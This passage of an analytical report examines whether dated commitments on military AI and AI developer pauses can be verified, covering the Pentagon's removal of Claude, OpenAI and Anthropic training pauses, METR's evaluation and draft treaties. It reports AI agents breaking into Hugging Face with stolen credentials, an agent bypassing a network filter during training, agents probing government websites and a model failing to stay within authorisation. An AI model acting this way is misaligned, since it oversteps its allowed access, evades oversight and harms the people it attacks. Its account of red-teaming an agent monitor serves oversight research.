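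These times are illustrative, but the order is probably right. It resembles the order for nuclear weapons, where the steps that took longest to reverse were generally also the easiest to observe. Of the four, only storage proves that the drones can't attack on their own, and it does so by preventing them from attacking at all. It doesn't show whether the state has drones it never listed.

### Limits on what inspectors can see

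Lamberth and Scharre would accept that drawback in some cases. They suggest that states regulate traits that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload, and leave each other free to choose the software. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, including remotely piloted ones. Cold War negotiators similarly banned whole classes of missile because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

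A broad ban also leaves less room for argument about definitions. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters, so it was technically allowed. A ban on "autonomous targeting" would invite similar disputes. If an operator presses a button once and a drone then attacks 50 vehicles, lawyers could disagree about who chose the targets.

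A broad ban, however, would require armies to give up far more. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), an earlier study by the same two analysts, concludes that a weapon's military value matters most in determining whether states want to limit it. Armies that already depend on small remotely piloted drones are unlikely to give them up to get rid of the autonomous ones.

Being armed is also a poor physical trait to rely on for small drones, since a soldier can attach a grenade to one bought in a shop. The approach suits large weapons better. An uncrewed warship has a known home port, and nobody can quickly convert a fishing boat into an equivalent vessel.

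States could also regulate behaviour, for example by agreeing how autonomous ships must act near other vessels. Another navy could see whether the ships complied, whatever code they ran. But an update could change their behaviour the next day, so compliance in peacetime would be weak evidence of how they would act in a war.

These difficulties help explain why Harack and colleagues expect severe political barriers to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Better technology might lower those barriers somewhat. Lamberth and Scharre mention methods that could one day confirm how a program behaves without revealing the program itself. A government would still have to let foreigners connect equipment to its weapons.

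### The order to remove Claude

In 2026 the American military set a deadline to stop using Anthropic's AI system, Claude, for reasons unrelated to arms control. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon now wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave some, including the Defense Department, six months to phase it out, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. About an hour and a half later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defence work. He said Anthropic would keep supplying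 the Pentagon for no more than six months, until 27 August at the latest.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued the detailed instructions in a memo dated 6 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the memo gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products from all systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Counted from the date of the memo, that period ended on 2 September. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work.

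Only Davies could grant an exemption. The activity had to be critical to a mission and directly support national security operations, with no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Some parts of the military set their own deadlines. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports from an internal memo that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by 1 September.

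The order was fairly well drafted as a dated commitment. It specified the people bound by it, the products, the deadline and the grounds for exceptions. But it gave outsiders no baseline, such as a list of the systems that ran Claude, and no independent body to check the result.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, the last day of Hegseth's six months, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also recognises that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, so the ruling did not require it to keep Claude.

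On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which the government had made under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

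### Did the Pentagon finish?

On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and the software company Palantir runs it. Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks.

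On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". If that is true, the department stopped using them 39 days after Hegseth's deadline and 33 days after the one in Davies's memo. Exemptions might explain the delay, but the BBC could not establish the reason.

The BBC had asked because its sources disagreed with the official account. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, cites several people who said Claude had been in use as recently as the week before, including in military operations against Iran. Several sources also said Claude was embedded in Maven. These statements are hard to reconcile with Michael's account, though some of the recent use may have been outside Maven.

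A spokesperson repeated the official statement in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said on television that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Palantir sells the platform that had to be converted, so Sankar had an interest in saying this.

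Michael's later answer was narrower. When a CNBC interviewer asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. The exchange appears in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an article about the interview. He may have been speaking loosely, but some other use is conceivable, because Judge Lin had noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws.

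It is also unclear what counts as removal. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal update, reports that government lawyers conceded to the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under an ordinary licence, to write software for a military system. Davies's memo seems stricter, since it told contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work altogether. Neither approach necessarily removes code that Claude wrote earlier. A treaty on military AI would have to settle whether software written by a banned model is itself banned.

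The public confirmations come from the Pentagon and one of its contractors. These may be enough for a government changing suppliers, but a rival state would want much stronger evidence before deciding whether to stand down its own systems.

### What the removal showed about dependence

The order came a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A source told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take days. He said a human still took part in the decisions.

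The Pentagon took about seven months, from 27 February to 5 October, to remove Claude, which people relied on heavily. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play". The Pentagon wanted Claude gone, controlled its own networks and had other suppliers ready to sign. A state reluctantly giving up a capability under a treaty would probably take longer or look harder for exceptions.

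This supports an argument Lamberth and Scharre made three years earlier, that it might be easier to ban weapons before armies have built them into their forces and come to depend on them. The US military, at least, has already done so with AI that sorts intelligence and suggests targets.

The removal barely reduced American readiness. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and xAI, and Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. A rival that treated the end of Claude as a reduction would be overlooking its replacements, like someone who counted the retired Minuteman II missiles and ignored the Minuteman IIIs.

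Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon now has several, so it could probably drop one much faster next time, and the loss would matter less. A meaningful commitment would therefore have to cover a function, such as suggesting targets to strike, regardless of which company's model performs it.

The court case also revealed that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. The company's limits on military use were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores. A foreign inspector would start with even less access than Anthropic had. Still, the scores show that a classified system can keep a record of its use, and a treaty could in principle let inspectors see a summary of such a record.

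The US government first claimed that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after the military had installed it, then dropped the claim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court still considered the company a risk, partly because it trained the model and could in theory supply updates. If an American court worries about updates to a program that the Pentagon itself runs, a rival state would have good reason to worry about updates to a program it had inspected only once.

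### The 2024 statement on nuclear launches

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise concerned use and left both countries' capabilities unchanged. It had no deadline or baseline and, like the 1994 detargeting pledge, no means of verification.

Either state could build a system that launches missiles automatically and leave it switched off without breaking the literal terms of the statement. The other state would have no way to check whether it was off. Lamberth and Scharre use nuclear command as their example of a military use of AI that an adversary probably could not observe.

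The statement also barely covers the steps before the decision. Suppose an AI system reports that 200 missiles are approaching, recommends a response and gives the president ten minutes to choose. A human still makes the decision, but almost everything the president knows about the situation comes from the system, and a promise limited to the final order does not change that.

Even so, the statement has some value, though it does not reduce readiness. The rule is simple and easy to keep, since few leaders would want to hand this decision to a computer. The United States had already made a similar declaration of its own in 2022. China's agreement gives officials in both countries something to cite if a general or a contractor proposes to automate the launch order, and it gives diplomats a place to start.

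### Which systems could others check?

People who think military AI cannot be verified can point out that the software survives every step in the drone example. A state that has stored 2,000 drones can load the same program onto new ones next month. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their "dead zone" for arms control. War increases the temptation to use the software, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which gives an army a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack alone.

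Restraint in war is also fragile. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the rules, the other nearly always did too. One false accusation that a state had restored autonomous targeting might be enough to end the agreement, because the state could hardly prove its innocence by showing that its drones don't have the capability now.

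The best reply is to choose weapons whose software hardly matters for verification. Suppose the state has 40 large uncrewed warships instead of 2,000 drones. Satellites can count the ships in port, and inspectors can watch crews unload the missiles and then seal the launchers, without anyone needing to know what the ships' computers can do. The state also could not secretly replace the ships in a month, because building a large ship requires a shipyard and takes a long time.

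Central systems such as Maven are harder to check than ships but easier than drones, because they depend on data centres, contractors and many users. Journalists had no inspection rights, but they learned from several people that the Pentagon was still using Claude. Inspectors could not rely on such sources in a country that imprisons people for talking.

The case for verification is convincing for ships, large aircraft and other weapons that are slow to replace, but much weaker for small drones. For now, a rival should assume that any armed drone outside a sealed container may be able to choose its own targets.

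## Have AI developers kept dated promises to slow down?

AI developers have found it easier to keep dated promises to publish documents than dated promises to give up computing power or time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and stopped or postponed some of their training. Almost everything the public knows about these pauses comes from the two companies, so it is hard to tell how much the pauses slowed AI development.

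### Promises made before 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team over four years. The team would work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and would focus on AI much more capable than humans. The promise had a percentage, a baseline and a period, but no interim milestones or auditor. The baseline was also fixed, while OpenAI kept buying chips. If the company's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, like that of the leading clusters, a fifth of its 2023 capacity running for all four years would amount to about 2 per cent of the computing OpenAI did in that time.

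OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after the promise. Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised 20 per cent. Without those people's accounts, outsiders might still not know whether OpenAI had kept its promise, because the four years formally run until July 2027.

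At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A list of published policies that METR dates to 8 February 2025 names eight companies, all Seoul signatories, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. Anyone could check online whether a company had kept this part of the promise. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. That part had no date, and each company chose its own thresholds.

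Anthropic had published such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of risk and required stronger safeguards at higher levels. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level.

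Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also pointed out that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise. To find out what had happened to the promise, readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from the version history.

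The policy also contained a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed it in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning had some merit, since a lone pause might hand the lead to a less careful developer. But it is a clear example of the commitment problem, because a rival that had relied on the pledge would have learned that Anthropic could delete it without asking anyone. Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, but Tech Trenches predicted in June that the company would never have to keep this pledge because one rival would always refuse.

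Anthropic has held models back before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. In October 2026 he wrote that it had held back another model, Mythos, from February to June, and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. If these accounts are right, both delays were longer than the present one. But he described them afterwards, so nobody could have held the company to a date. Keeping a model off the market also does not always keep everyone out. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

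### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's AI newsletter, lists this pause and new security controls as OpenAI's response to the hack.

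The halt covered "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training normally follows pretraining, and "deployment-focused" presumably means it prepares a model for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

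A company can make up for a two-week halt by training 4 per cent more in the other fifty weeks of the year. That would be a serious weakness in a promise to reduce readiness, but OpenAI halted to fix its security controls, and two weeks may have been enough for that or far too little. Outsiders learned of the halt only after it had begun, and OpenAI's own statement is the only evidence of how long it lasted.

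The next pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet connections and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

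Most pauses on release leave a company free to use its models internally. OpenAI's pause restricted internal use too, because an agent without tools can't run code or search files, which makes it far less useful to a researcher. But outsiders had no list of the "most capable" models, so OpenAI could have moved some work to a slightly less capable model that the pause didn't cover.

OpenAI set no end date for the pause and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It has since introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and published test results for it, so it must have resumed at least some testing of its strongest models. Outsiders cannot tell from the release when the pause ended, whether OpenAI lifted all of it at once, or which new safeguards it considered sufficient.

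METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR presented this as a test of the monitoring system, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had kept to its pause.

On 28 September news emerged that OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Outsiders could check this decision better than the others, because they could see whether the model was on sale. But it limited OpenAI less than it seemed to, because the company kept the weights and cancelling one version did not stop it from introducing the next.

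### Anthropic's delay and its share prospectus

Before Anthropic announced its own delay, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. The piece, published in September 2026, gave no number, baseline or date for the slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the piece was published.

The November essay was more specific. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage about the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to gain time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Unlike OpenAI, it said that no incident had prompted the delay.

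Anthropic had disclosed a delay five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches cites the prospectus the company filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The statement appeared among the risk factors, where the company also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

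The filing came in October, before the run was supposed to start in November. So Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay or to explain a missed start date. But it could have already known in October that the run would be late for some other reason.

The published dates give only months, so Anthropic's move from a November start to a January one could be a delay of anywhere from 32 to 91 days. A delay of exactly six weeks would reach January only if the original date was 20 November or later. Any earlier date would mean a longer delay, so an auditor would need to know the original day.

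Anthropic also introduced the 14-day wait before researchers may use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. It has held back the general release of some newer models until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse. The table compares these steps with OpenAI's.

| Measure | Scope | Baseline an outsider would need | Dates | Outside evidence | Who decides on resumption |
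|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week halt | Reinforcement learning for deployment | How much was running before | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The company's statements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest run | One planned run | Its original start date | Held until 28 August | The company's statements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Which models and jobs it covered | Announced by 25 September, no end date | A later model shows that some work resumed | OpenAI |
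| GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | The October launch plan | No end date | The model was not on sale | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | The start of one pretraining run | The original day in November | At least six weeks, until January | The October prospectus | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model in capability research | The day its training finished | 14 days for each model | The company's statements | It ends automatically |
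| Anthropic's release hold | Some newer models | A list of those models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Which models are on sale | Anthropic |

In six of the seven cases, the company that made the promise also decides when it ends. The exception is the 14-day wait, which has a fixed length. But according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes all of Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can drop the wait too.

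### Did Anthropic really postpone the run?

Even the critic at Tech Trenches, who complains that no outsider can check the delay, believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

That risk is a useful but limited check. An investor who sued would have to show that Anthropic had never planned an earlier start, and probably that the false claim had affected the share price. The disclosure is more believable because a company selling shares has little reason to invent bad news about its next product. But lawyers tend to fill the risk section of a prospectus with warnings, because omitting one is more dangerous than including an unnecessary one. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic postponed a run, but much weaker evidence of when the run would otherwise have started.

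In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asks whether the delay might be a normal gap between training runs. Archimedes suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and could spend the coming weeks on later stages of their training.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October. After finishing three runs in about four months, Anthropic might well have needed a few weeks before it could start another.

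The delay could be genuine but shorter than it looks. Suppose Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November, but its engineers would not have been ready until 10 December. If it then starts on 5 January, the decision about security has delayed the start by 26 days, not 46. An evaluator could check when the company had reserved the chips and when the data and code were ready.

Anthropic could also have fixed its baseline in advance without revealing it. It could have published a hash of its training schedule in October, then released the schedule in January. Anyone could then have checked that the company had not rewritten the schedule in between, but not whether it had ever meant to follow it.

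Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would speak out if the company used its announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. A six-week pause gives people little time to do so. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report within six weeks is about 11 per cent with 50 people and 69 per cent with 500. The risk of exposure is still a real deterrent for a company that values its reputation, because frontier runs involve many people and employees could come forward later. But a later report would not help anyone who had to decide in December whether to match the delay.

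### How much did the delay cost?

People give more weight to a promise if keeping it requires a bigger sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Associated Press also quotes him as saying they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests a much smaller sacrifice. Amodei is talking about the race between companies, where reaching customers six weeks late may hurt, while Lifland is talking about when dangerous AI arrives, which depends on much besides one pretraining run.

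The financial cost of a delay depends on how the company uses its chips in the meantime. If the 50,000 chips in the illustrative run described earlier stood idle for six weeks, the company would lose about $100 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Anthropic kept serving customers and running smaller experiments, and it could use the waiting chips for either, which would make the delay cost far less.

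Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, but the rise is very weak evidence about the cost of the delay. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected it. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was also adding the company to its global indexes that day, as Tech Trenches points out, and index funds had to buy the shares whatever the essay contained.

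RogerDearnaley, also commenting on LessWrong, argues that critics overlook Anthropic's other sacrifices, particularly moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100, including people who now lead capabilities work. Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

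Moving 100 people may be a stronger sign of intent than moving a start date, because it takes longer to reverse and costs the company something every month. But it is hard to measure from outside, because someone who makes a model more reliable at following instructions may be doing both alignment work and product development.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but writes that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force it to act in ways that are not obvious. Such circumstances could explain the delay. Stolen weights would be a commercial disaster as well as a safety problem, so Anthropic might have wanted better security before such a large investment even if it cared only about profit. In that case the delay would be just as useful, but it would be a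 poor guide to what the company will do when safety and profit conflict.

### The 14-day wait

Lotz reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance. He wants a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

If all three of the unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October had advanced the frontier, the rule's 14-day waits would have added up to 42 days in about four months. Capabilities researchers would have had to use an older model for about a third of that time.

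Researchers might notice the loss if they had to do without the newest model. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the gain they reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews and are surely not exact, since the company's measured progress only doubled.

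The rule's 14-day wait starts when training ends, so researchers could use an unfinished version of the model before then unless the company forbids that too. Developers also test new models for safety before relying on them, and if this takes two weeks anyway, the wait changes little.

Alignment, security and safety work are exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts. For example, researchers could use the new model during the wait to find out why an older one stops partway through long tasks. They might call this a reliability study, but the result would also help them build a more capable successor. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt. Tech Trenches replies that he does not say anyone checks that the wait is observed or records which jobs used the new model.

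Its author compares the wait to the written rules he gives his coding agents, one of which twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. He trusts rules more when software enforces them. Anthropic could enforce the wait in software by locking the new weights for 14 days so that only approved safety projects could load them. The lock would log every exception, and an evaluator could check a sample of the log after each wait. This would be much easier than most verification proposed for states, because the evaluator would already be inside the company and would not need new hardware.

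### Releases on hold

Holding back a model's release protects the public from its misuse, which is Anthropic's reason for doing so, but it does little to slow development. Anthropic's staff were speeding up their research with the same unreleased models that METR studied.

Customers barely noticed the difference. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

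### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The study is separate from the company's promised programme of admitting embedded evaluators and began well before it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). News reports sometimes confuse the two.

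METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any increase came from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

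METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies.

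METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and that research continues while the next pretraining run is on hold. Of Anthropic's measures, the wait comes closest to addressing that cause, but each wait lasts only 14 days.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12. To return to its earlier average pace by pausing, a company in that position would have to stop completely for half the year. Postponing one run by six weeks while other research continues would slow progress far less.

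### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The company could redact anything not already public, and it redacted extensively. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

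McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the danger METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but it is much less persuasive for the date a run was due to start, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how to train a model.

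Readers of the public report therefore have to trust METR, and its record gives them some reason to. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations. But METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and it depends on the companies for access.

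Anthropic's August risk report shows what such a reader can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain and more reassuring than the full text.

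METR also questioned how Anthropic had applied its own limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Such disagreements are a serious problem for any promise that takes effect at a threshold, because the company may honestly believe it has not reached it.

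### Did METR check the pause?

Nothing METR has published suggests that it did. Its study was about acceleration and ended on 29 October, before the run was originally due to begin. In late November, METR's website listed no report on whether any developer had kept to a pause. Its staff may have seen the original schedule among the forecasts for a future model, but they have not said so publicly.

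The embedded evaluators are better placed to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from 15 October, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. But to find out whether a large training run had started, they would probably need only a list of the jobs running on the company's clusters.

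Their right to publish also seems broad enough. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it may require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.

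These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. But it still chooses its evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. METR has asked for rules that would help, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of what evaluators could not see.

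METR would not have to publish much about the delay. In January it could give the planned and actual start dates of Anthropic's pretraining run and say whether any other large run had taken its place. If Anthropic redacted the dates, METR could still report whether at least six weeks had passed between them.

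## What would a law or treaty with fixed dates need to say?

A law or treaty that limits AI for a fixed time must say what it limits, when the limit starts, who inspects, what happens after a breach, and how the limit ends. The main proposals are vaguest about how the limits end, and most of the limits would last until somebody judges that AI has become safe enough. The clearest exception is Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one.

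### Two draft treaties

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, so the agreement would halt progress towards it for as long as the safety work takes, potentially decades. An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap has the same upper threshold but much weaker provisions for implementing it.

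| Clause | US–China agreement | Compute cap treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | New training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP |
| Allowed under supervision | Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP |
| Start | In stages | 60 days after the second state ratifies |
| Inspection | Continuous access to chip sites, and challenge inspections within 24 hours | States report their own hardware and promise to negotiate inspections |
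| Breach | Sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Changing the thresholds | A technical body can act at once if waiting is dangerous | A conference reviews them at least once a year |
| Leaving | 12 months, while the state helps to neutralise its chip sites | Six months' notice |
| End | When developers can build superintelligence safely | When a new agency has compelling evidence of safety |

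Both drafts would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the permitted amount, according to Scher and colleagues. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

The drafts treat existing models differently. The US–China agreement would let people keep using them. The compute cap treaty would ban civilian and military use of any system above the threshold. A state that joined today would therefore have to withdraw the leading chatbots, which would reduce readiness immediately.

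The US–China draft would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. The owner of such a cluster could therefore break the approval rule within weeks, but could hardly carry out a run that the agreement bans outright.

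This margin would shrink as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, after five years those 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP model in about eight weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. If so, political will could sustain a pause only while dangerous runs stay above that size.

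Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly for this reason. The coalition could also lower its thresholds. According to MIRI, the technical body's emergency changes would take effect immediately and hold for 30 days unless the governing council objected. But each reduction in the permitted cluster size would bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

### Starting dates and breaches

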